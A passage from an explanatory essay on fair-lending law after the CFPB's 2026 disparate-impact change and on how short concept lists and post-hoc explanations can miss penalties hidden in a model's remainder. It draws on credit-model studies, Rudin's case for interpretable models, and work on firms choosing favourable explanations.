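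Enforcement changed earlier. In 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Consumer groups, vendors sue CFPB over changes to fair lending enforcement* (2026). By spring 2026, the CFPB had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

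The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the change should therefore matter most for credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some business lending. The credit card models in Blattner and colleagues' study would fall into this group.

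States can also keep their own standards. New Jersey has a disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's change. The National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, two fair housing and lending groups, filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026, with two companies that help lenders detect discrimination. One of the companies, SolasAI, supplied tools for Blattner and colleagues' study. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback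 of Fair Lending Protections*). The amended regulation was still in effect on 8 November, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

### Arguments over the change

The CFPB argues mainly from the text of the Act. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the agency says the Act doesn't mention disparate impact and lacks the language about effects that supports such claims under other statutes. It adds that the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, relied only on the legislative history of the 1976 amendments. If Congress didn't create this liability, an agency can't create it by regulation, even if it would be useful.

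The plaintiffs in the first lawsuit read the same text differently. They argue that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics uses the same kind of language that the Supreme Court found sufficient for disparate-impact claims in *Griggs*. Blattner and colleagues noted in their 2023 study that the Court had not ruled on whether the Act allows such claims. National Law Review's *Fair Housing Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Rollback* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs also object to the procedure, including the short comment period. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

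The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) argues that a ban on intentional discrimination is inadequate for AI systems because developers rarely design them to discriminate, and outsiders often can't inspect them. Blattner and colleagues' results support the first part of this argument, since large gaps appeared in models that never used race. But the results don't show how much of each gap was unjustified, because the groups' default rates also differed. Under the old standard, lenders and courts had to separate the justified part of a gap from the unjustified part by examining business need and possible alternatives.

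In the same study, one of the automated methods found fairer models without using race in its search, so a lender does not have to give race to either the model or the search. The lender would still have to compare the candidate models' results by race before choosing one, and that comparison may be enough to raise the association's objection to race-conscious choices.

### A group-gap test for concept lists

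Whatever lenders must do, we can use the first part of their review to test a concept list. The test measures the gap between two groups' average scores and then asks how much of it remains among responses that have the same listed concepts:

remaining gap = Σₖ pₖ [s̄₁(k) − s̄₂(k)].

Each k is a combination of the listed concepts, such as "long and cites a source". The share of all responses with that combination is pₖ, and s̄₁(k) and s̄₂(k) are the two groups' average scores within it. The listed concepts account for the difference between the groups if the remaining gap is close to zero, and for none of it on average if the remaining gap is as large as the original.

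Blattner and colleagues made a similar calculation for credit models. They took each model's five most important features, divided applicants into 32 sets by whether they were above or below the median on each feature, and compared the groups within each set. For the four models in the first table of this section, the gap in predicted risk fell from 9–12 percentage points to 1 or 2. Each model's top five features therefore accounted for roughly 80–90% of the gap, though the published figures are too rounded to give an exact share.

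The list "length" does much worse in the running example. Here the groups are responses in standard and non-standard English:

| Responses | Average score, standard English | Average score, non-standard English | Accepted, standard English | Accepted, non-standard English | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.7 | 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| Not medical | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
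| Medical | 1 | −2 | 50% | 0% | 0 |

The gap between the two groups' averages is 0.3. It is still 0.3 among long responses (2 versus 1.7) and among short ones (0 versus −0.3), so length accounts for none of the gap, even though length alone predicts 99.5% of the model's decisions.

A reviewer wouldn't notice the problem from the acceptance rates either. The ratio of 0.9 passes the four-fifths rule, even though the model rejects every medical response in non-standard English. It passes because only 10% of responses are on medical topics. If 25% were, the same model would have a ratio of 0.75 and fail. The standardised mean difference is 0.29, which is above the usual target of 0.2 but well below the values for the credit models.

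Adding "medical topic" to the list doesn't reduce the average remaining gap. The gap is 3 within medical responses and 0 within the others, so the weighted average is still 0.3. But the separate results show that the gap is entirely in the medical responses. A tester should therefore report the gap for each combination of concepts as well as the average. Ten yes-or-no concepts make 1,024 combinations, many with few or no responses, so a tester would probably use a regression for the average and examine only some combinations directly.

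If we add "non-standard English" to the list, every combination of concepts contains only one of the two groups, so we can't compare the groups within a combination. We can still check whether a surrogate predicts the gap between them. A surrogate with separate weights for length, non-standard English and medical topic predicts the average gap of 0.3 exactly, but it predicts the same gap on every topic, when the true gaps are 3 and 0.

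A concept can also account for a gap without affecting the model's score. The original invented model ignores spelling errors, but a list that names only spelling errors accounts for 54% of the 0.15 gap between native and non-native speakers, because the errors tend to occur in responses in non-standard English. As with citations, we can find this out with an intervention. If we correct only the spelling in a response, the score doesn't change.

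The later steps of the review also apply to a concept list. Someone might defend the penalty on medical responses in non-standard English by arguing that these responses contain more dangerous mistakes. A reviewer could check this by comparing the medical accuracy of responses in standard and non-standard English. If the argument is right, a model that scores accuracy directly might serve the same purpose without penalising correct advice for its English.

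Small groups make the test harder to run. A random sample of 1,000 responses contains only about ten medical responses in non-standard English. If the model accepted half of these, as it does in standard English, the chance of it rejecting all ten would be about 1 in 1,000, so ten rejections would be good evidence of a difference. But a tester who compared the groups on a hundred topics, with ten responses for each, would have about a 9% chance of seeing ten rejections on at least one topic by luck. It would be worth collecting more responses on that topic before drawing a conclusion.

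## What a short list leaves out

A list that contains only "length" predicts 99.5% of the invented model's decisions but accounts for none of the gap between standard and non-standard English. Both can be true because fitting a linear list splits a model's score into two parts:

s(x) = [b₀ + b₁c₁(x) + … + bₖcₖ(x)] + r(x).

The list describes the part in brackets. The remainder, r(x), is everything else that affects the score. When we fit the weights by least squares, the remainder averages zero and is uncorrelated with every listed concept, so we can't tell from the weights what it contains.

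For the invented model, the best fit with length alone is 2L − 0.03. This leaves a remainder of 0.03 − 3WT, which is 0.03 for 99% of responses and −2.97 for the 1% that are in non-standard English and on a medical topic. Length accounts for 92% of the variance, but a list with only length on it omits the 3-point penalty for those responses, which is larger than the 2-point effect of length.

R² depends only on the average squared size of the remainder. Imagine another model that scores responses 2L, then adds 0.3 if the response has some property unrelated to length and subtracts 0.3 otherwise. If half of all responses have the property, length again captures 92% of the variance. But this remainder never changes a decision, because long responses still score at least 1.7 and short ones at most 0.3. In the first model, the remainder causes the rejection of one long response in a hundred.

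*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that an explanation simpler than the model by more than a fixed constant must differ from it on at least one input. The proof measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If an explanation matched the model on every input, any program for the explanation would also compute the model, so the model couldn't be more complex. The theorem doesn't establish how much the differing input matters, and it could be a response that nobody would ever write.

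### When the remainder matters

A short list can leave out interactions between concepts. As the comparison between groups showed, a list with non-standard English and medical topic as separate terms predicts the same 0.3-point gap on every topic. It therefore misdescribes the effects of both concepts, even though it includes every concept the model uses.

Rare cases matter because even a small percentage can be a lot of responses, and the same people may face them repeatedly. If the invented model scores a million responses, the penalty makes it reject about 5,000 long ones. The list "length" would describe the model poorly for a nurse who answers only medical questions, half of them in non-standard English, because the model would reject half of her long answers.

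A shift in the data can make rare cases common. Suppose a medical website adopts the invented model, so that every response is on a medical topic and nothing else changes. The R² of the old length surrogate falls from 0.92 to 0.51, and the model now rejects one long response in ten. The model still uses length exactly as the list claims, and lengthening a response still raises its score by 2, but the part that the list omits now matters more. This differs from the earlier example in which writers started adding citations, where the shift exposed a concept that the model never used.

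*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports similar failures in real networks after some of their internal calculations were simplified, for instance by keeping only the main directions along which their internal numbers vary. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar data but diverged from them, often doing worse, on new kinds of data such as unfamiliar programming languages. The discarded details therefore seem to have included some that helped with unfamiliar inputs. The experiments tested simplified networks rather than lists of concepts, but a list selected for its fit to familiar data has the same weakness.

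The absence of a concept from a good list therefore doesn't show that the model ignores it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, makes the same point about simplified models in general. A simplified model can lack a mechanism that the original has, because the two can reach the same output in different ways. The survey suggests looking for a mathematical limit on how much the two models' internal calculations can differ when their outputs match to a given degree.

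### A regulator who sees only the list

Regulators may have to set rules for a model even though they can read only a short description of it. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses this situation as a game between a regulator and a lender. The lender wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator also cares about something else, such as differences between groups, but can't examine the whole model because it is too complex or the lender keeps it secret.

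The regulator sees only a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few chosen variables. The game then has two steps:

1. The regulator announces what weights the variables must have in this regression.
2. The lender chooses the model it likes best among those whose regression has the required weights.

Let f^A be the model that the lender would choose without any rule. If x_S stands for the listed variables and β^A for their weights in the regression of f^A, the remainder is

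r^A(x) = f^A(x) − x_S·β^A.

Proposition 1 of the paper states that if the regulator requires the weights β^P, the lender's best choice is

f̂(x) = x_S·β^P + r^A(x).

The regulator controls the listed part, and the lender leaves the remainder unchanged. Because the remainder is uncorrelated with the listed variables, the lender's squared error splits into one term for the listed part and another for the remainder. A rule that changes the first term gives the lender no reason to change the remainder.

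The proof assumes that the lender minimises squared error, that the explanation is a linear regression on a fixed set of variables, and that the lender can choose among models that include at least the linear ones. It also assumes that the regulator knows as much about the population of applicants as the lender does, which separates the difficulty of reading a complex model from that of regulating a firm with private data. The lender in this game isn't trying to deceive anyone, but the rule still doesn't constrain the part of the model that the explanation leaves out.

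Suppose a reviewer wants the invented model to score every response 2L, with no penalty, but sees only the regression on length. The regression gives 2L − 0.03, so the reviewer requires it to give 2L. The developer complies by adding 0.03 to every score. This leaves the 3-point penalty in place and changes no decisions.

### When a simple model is better

The regulator could instead allow only models that are simple enough to read in full, such as a linear regression on a few variables. Such a model has no remainder, but it may predict badly. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that the choice between this policy and regulating complex models through a list depends on why the regulator and the lender disagree.

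The buyer and the vendor of a model may want the same prediction for any given person and differ only in which people they care about most. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess use the example of a hospital that buys a screening tool developed on other hospitals' patients. A flexible tool can predict the risk correctly for each kind of patient, so it is best for both the hospital and the vendor. A simple tool has to compromise between kinds of patient, and the vendor's best compromise may suit the hospital badly. In this case, the theorem favours the flexible tool even without a list. It holds only if every kind of patient at the hospital also occurs in the vendor's population, and it ignores errors from limited data.

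The regulator and the lender may also want different predictions for the same person. Let f be the lender's ideal model and f^P the regulator's. The complex model with a list is then better for the regulator if and only if

min_β E[(f − f^P − x₁·β)²] < min_β E[(f^P − x₂·β)²],

where x₁ contains the variables on the list, x₂ contains the variables in the simple model, and E is the average over the population. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the list can't express, which the regulator therefore can't correct. The right side is the part of the regulator's ideal that the simple model can't express. The regulator should allow complexity when the disagreement is easier to describe than the ideal model.

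In the invented example, the disagreement is the penalty, −3WT. A list with only length captures none of it, so the left side is 0.0891, the variance of the penalty. The reviewer's ideal is 2L, which a simple model reproduces perfectly, so the right side is 0. By the theorem, the reviewer should therefore insist on the simple model.

The result can change even if the penalty stays the same. Suppose that responses also differ in many small aspects of quality unrelated to their length, and that both the developer and the reviewer want the score to reflect them. If these aspects add 0.2 to the variance of the score, the right side becomes 0.2, because a model that uses only length misses them. The left side is still 0.0891, so the theorem now favours the complex model. Both sides of the condition are averages, and a large penalty on 1% of responses has little effect on an average. This criterion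 is therefore unsuitable for a reviewer who considers that penalty intolerable.

### A list aimed at the disagreement

A regulator who allows complex models still has to decide which variables to list. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess call the usual choice the agnostic explainer. It is the list that captures as much as possible of the model's average behaviour, so it minimises

E[(f − x_S·β)²].

Theorem 2 shows that when the regulator and the lender want different predictions for the same person, the best list of a given length instead minimises

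E[(f − f^P − x_S·β)²].

The targeted explainer follows from Proposition 1, because the regulator can correct only what the list shows. Listing a variable is useless to a regulator who agrees with the lender about how the model should treat it, however much that variable contributes to the predictions.

The paper illustrates this with a company that lets a manager choose a model for screening job applicants. Half of the applicants have a degree, and a smaller share have gaps in their employment history. If both facts affect the score by similar amounts, an agnostic list with one variable includes the degree, because applicants vary more in whether they have one. If the company agrees with how the model treats degrees but worries that it penalises career gaps, which may be more common among women, the targeted list includes career gaps instead. This list describes the model's average behaviour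 less well, but it gives the company control over the part it wants to change.

For a regulator who wants a smaller gap between groups, the targeted list takes an unexpected form. Suppose the regulator subtracts λ times the difference in average predictions from the value of a model. The regulator's ideal model is then

f^P(x) = f(x) − [λ / (2ḡ(1 − ḡ))] × (g(x) − ḡ),

where g(x) is the share of people with file x who belong to the majority group and ḡ is the majority's share of the whole population. The ideal model lowers predictions for people whose files resemble the majority's and raises them for the rest. Since the whole disagreement is proportional to g(x) − ḡ, the best list consists of the variables that best predict group membership, whether or not they help predict repayment. The lender's model doesn't need to use race for this to work.

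This result is compatible with the tests on credit models because the two lists have different purposes. In those tests, the list had to identify features that produced a gap, and methods that ignored the model's reliance on a feature did badly. Here, the regulator uses the list to adjust the model, and a variable that the model hardly uses can still be a good means of adjusting it. The result also depends on the form of the penalty. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess note that if the penalty grew with the square of the gap, it could be better to list variables that matter for both group membership and repayment.

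### The test on credit cards

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested how much targeting helps in practice, using about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The models predicted from 518 variables whether each person would default within two years. The complex models used XGBoost, while a "simple" model was a linear regression on five variables. The lists also had five variables. The researchers chose the variables for both the simple models and the lists with the lasso, since checking every possible set of five would have taken too long. They calculated the regulated models from the formula in Proposition 1.

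They inferred race from names and addresses, as in the later credit study. About 20% of the sample belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. The table shows results for the one-fifth of files they set aside for testing, if everyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85% is approved. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap favours the majority.

| Model | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average predicted repayment | Mean squared error |
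|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no rule | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, agnostic list | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted list | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's weights | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's weights | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, regulator's ideal | −2.3 | 0.9 | 0.1077 |

The agnostic list reduces the approval gap from 4.5 points to 0.9, and the targeted list reduces it almost to zero. Both complex models also predict repayment better than either simple model. According to the paper, the lender and the regulator would both prefer a complex model with either list to a simple model, and the regulator would do best with the targeted list. The researchers report similar results with longer lists.

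The paper's introduction says that a simple model reduces the approval gap "by only 1.0 percentage points". In the detailed results, the regulator's simple model reduces the gap by 3.5 points, to 1.0, and even the lender's own simple model reduces it by 2.7 points. The simple models therefore close the gap much better than the introduction suggests, and the main argument against them is their larger prediction errors.

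The targeted list also looks less successful in the other columns. The gap in average predictions, which is the measure the regulator in the theory cares about, falls only from 10.1 points to 4.0, and the regulator's simple model has a smaller gap. The approval gap is close to zero at this cutoff, but it would be negative under the regulator's ideal model, so zero isn't a natural endpoint, and another cutoff could give a different result. The loss of accuracy isn't trivial either, since the model with the targeted list has the same squared error as a logistic regression that uses only a commercial credit score.

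The two lists share two variables. The other three on the agnostic list describe past trouble with repayment, such as the percentage of accounts on which the person had ever fallen behind. The other three on the targeted list are the average credit card limit, a measure of whether the person recently paid off card balances in full, and a flag for a missing credit limit on a recent premium card. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess suggest that these variables reflect access to credit, which may be more closely related to historical exclusion. The targeted list also has a flag for a missing premium-card balance. The two flags match to four decimal places in their correlations with default and with minority status, so they probably mark almost the same people, and one of them adds little to the list.

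Targeting helped much less in a second application, in which the regulator worried about losses in a recession. The researchers assumed that 50,000 people whose card applications had recently failed would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise. The agnostic list reduced the unregulated lender's squared error in the recession from 0.1778 to 0.1564, and the targeted list reduced it to 0.1555. Both lists mainly described past credit problems, because the variables that predict default in general also identify the people most at risk in a recession. A targeted list is worth the effort when the regulator's concern involves different variables from the ones that dominate the model's average behaviour.

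### What targeting misses

A fix based on the wrong description of a problem can leave the problem in place. Suppose the reviewer of the invented model notices that responses in non-standard English score 0.3 lower on average, lists non-standard English as a concept, and requires its weight to be zero. Following Proposition 1, the developer adds 0.3 to the score of every such response and changes nothing else.

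| Responses | Score difference for non-standard English, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Not medical | 0 | +0.3 |
| Medical | −3 | −2.7 |
| All | −0.3 | 0 |

The average gap is now zero, but the penalty on medical topics is still 2.7 points, and responses on other topics get an unintended bonus. No decision changes. For example, a long medical response in non-standard English now scores −0.7 instead of −1, and the model still rejects it. Even if the reviewer also lists medical topic as a separate term, the two kinds of English still differ by 2.7 points on medical topics.

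A reviewer can completely remove the penalty for non-standard English on a medical topic by listing that combination as a single concept, with a rule that sets its weight to zero. But the reviewer has to know about the combination to list it. The theory assumes that the regulator already knows exactly how the lender's ideal model differs from their own and only has to express the difference in a few variables, but in practice finding the difference may take most of the effort.

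The objective also matters. A regulator who cares only about the average gap would be satisfied with the bonus of 0.3, because the formula for the ideal model adjusts everyone with the same chance of belonging to the group by the same amount. The formula treats a small disadvantage for everyone and a large one for a few as equivalent if their averages match. Someone who objects specifically to the medical penalty needs an objective that includes it, such as the gap within each topic.

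Timing affects what a regulator can find out. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) compares rules that apply before a firm trains its model, between training and deployment, and after deployment. Rules set before training, such as a ban on certain inputs, can't take account of the model that results. Rules based on later outcomes can punish a lender for the effects of a recession, and they take effect only after people have been harmed. The researchers see most promise in checking the trained model before anyone uses it, which is when a list like the ones above would apply. They warn that such checks can cost more than measuring outcomes, because the regulator may need the training data and has to evaluate a complex model.

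### Using a model that needs no explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models, whose form is restricted so that people can follow the actual calculation, instead of on explanations of black boxes. An explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one could replace the model. If explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, they are wrong the other 10%, and a person who receives one can't tell whether it is right. Rudin would call such explanations "summaries of predictions", which is a fair name for a short list that has passed only a fidelity test.

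Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to its scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after taking age and criminal history into account. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with those two factors. A remainder can also mislead in this way, because if the true effect of age is a curve, a linear model misses part of it and can attribute that part to a listed variable that correlates with it.

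The usual objection to interpretable models is that they predict less well. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, where she finds that methods often perform about equally well. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest within two years for:

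- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

Another of Rudin's examples is a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black-box model of default and then explain it. Her team instead submitted an additive model, which needs no separate explanation, and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models did as well as the others on the competition's data.

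Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such results. Many different models can often fit a limited dataset with nearly the same accuracy. If these models are numerous and varied enough, people can probably understand at least one of them, though finding it may take a lot of computing and expertise. By this argument, accurate interpretable models are likely in many fields but not guaranteed in any particular case.

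She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require firms to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She expects firms to resist, because they can charge for a secret model more easily than for three rules that anyone can copy.

*Unpacking the Black Box* shows in theory that a ban on complex models can leave everyone worse off, and in its credit data both the lender and the regulator prefer a complex model with a well-chosen list. But the simple model in that comparison is a linear regression on five variables. A linear regression on all 518 variables has a squared error of 0.0959, compared with 0.0934 for XGBoost and 0.1103 for the lender's five-variable model. About 85% of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from dropping variables, and only 15% from requiring the model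 to be linear.

That is good evidence against limiting a credit model to five variables but weak evidence against interpretable models in general, because an additive model with many variables could come close to XGBoost. It is less clear whether such a model would count as interpretable. Its contributions sum exactly to the score, so a lender could give an applicant exact reasons, as with a scorecard. But nobody can keep 518 weights in mind, and a list of the five largest contributions would again leave part of the score unexplained. Rudin herself describes sparsity as a useful measure of interpretability for structured data, because people can handle only about seven items at once.

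The two positions are also closer than they look. Rudin's rule applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well, and Theorem 1 favours a simple model whenever the regulator's ideal is simple. The positions differ most over errors in individual cases. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess judge a policy by its average result, so a complex model with a few unexplained decisions can be the better choice. Rudin's concern is that those few decisions may be the ones that keep someone in prison.

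With an interpretable model such as the invented one, anyone who can read s = 2L − 3WT can see the penalty and object to it, but the developer can still include it. For real text, however, another model has to decide whether a response is long, medical or in non-standard English, and a penalty can hide in that step, as it did in the bottleneck version whose only concept was "long". Rudin acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images. She points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, such as a typical head or wing, and reports that they are about as accurate as the black-box networks they came from.

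### Explanations chosen by an interested party

The regulator in *Unpacking the Black Box* chooses the list, but in many real cases the firm that built the model also writes the explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish these cases from cooperative ones. A developer looking for a bug wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank that has refused a loan has a reason to prefer one that the applicant can't use to challenge the refusal.

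The bank doesn't have to lie, because it can choose among many defensible explanations. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect the result:

- the explanation method
- the settings of that method
- the exact model, among several of similar accuracy
- the reference data with which the method compares the applicant

They illustrate most of these choices with small experiments. Four methods gave markedly different explanations of one prediction about one person, with the model and data unchanged. Counterfactual explanations state what would have had to differ for the decision to change. On German credit data, each person had more than 100 of them, and a bank could pick any one. On medical data about diabetes, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but even when they agreed, SHAP could explain the prediction differently for each model.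 Changing the reference can also change the leading reason, as the invented scorecard showed.

Once someone fixes the question, such as which single correction would raise the score most, the answer can be exact, as it was in the tests on the invented model. The evidence therefore doesn't require Bordt and colleagues' conclusion that a complex model generally has no single true reason that an examiner could hold the bank to. Their argument is strongest when the firm can choose the question after seeing the answers. A rule that fixed the method, its settings and the reference data in advance would remove much of this freedom, though the firm could still choose among models of similar accuracy.

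If reviewers use a fixed method to explain models, a determined firm that knows the method can build a model that looks harmless under it.

Bordt and colleagues advise an outside examiner to test the model directly. Even checking that an explanation matches the model requires being able to run the model on chosen inputs. An examiner who can do that can measure differences between groups, on data the examiner chooses, without relying on the firm's account of its model. Bordt and colleagues call the firm's explanations useless at that point. An explanation may still help the examiner choose what to test first, which is valuable when a model has hundreds of inputs, but the examiner shouldn't test only what the explanation mentions. In the invented model, a firm could truthfully report that length drives the scores, and an examiner who tested only length would confirm the report and never find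 the penalty.

Their criticism covers explanations of single decisions, produced after the fact, in disputes between parties with opposing interests. They expect much of it not to apply to interpretable models, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested such models against a developer with something to hide. Even with full access to the code and training data, an examiner would need considerable staff and money to work out what difference each of the developer's many reasonable-looking choices made.
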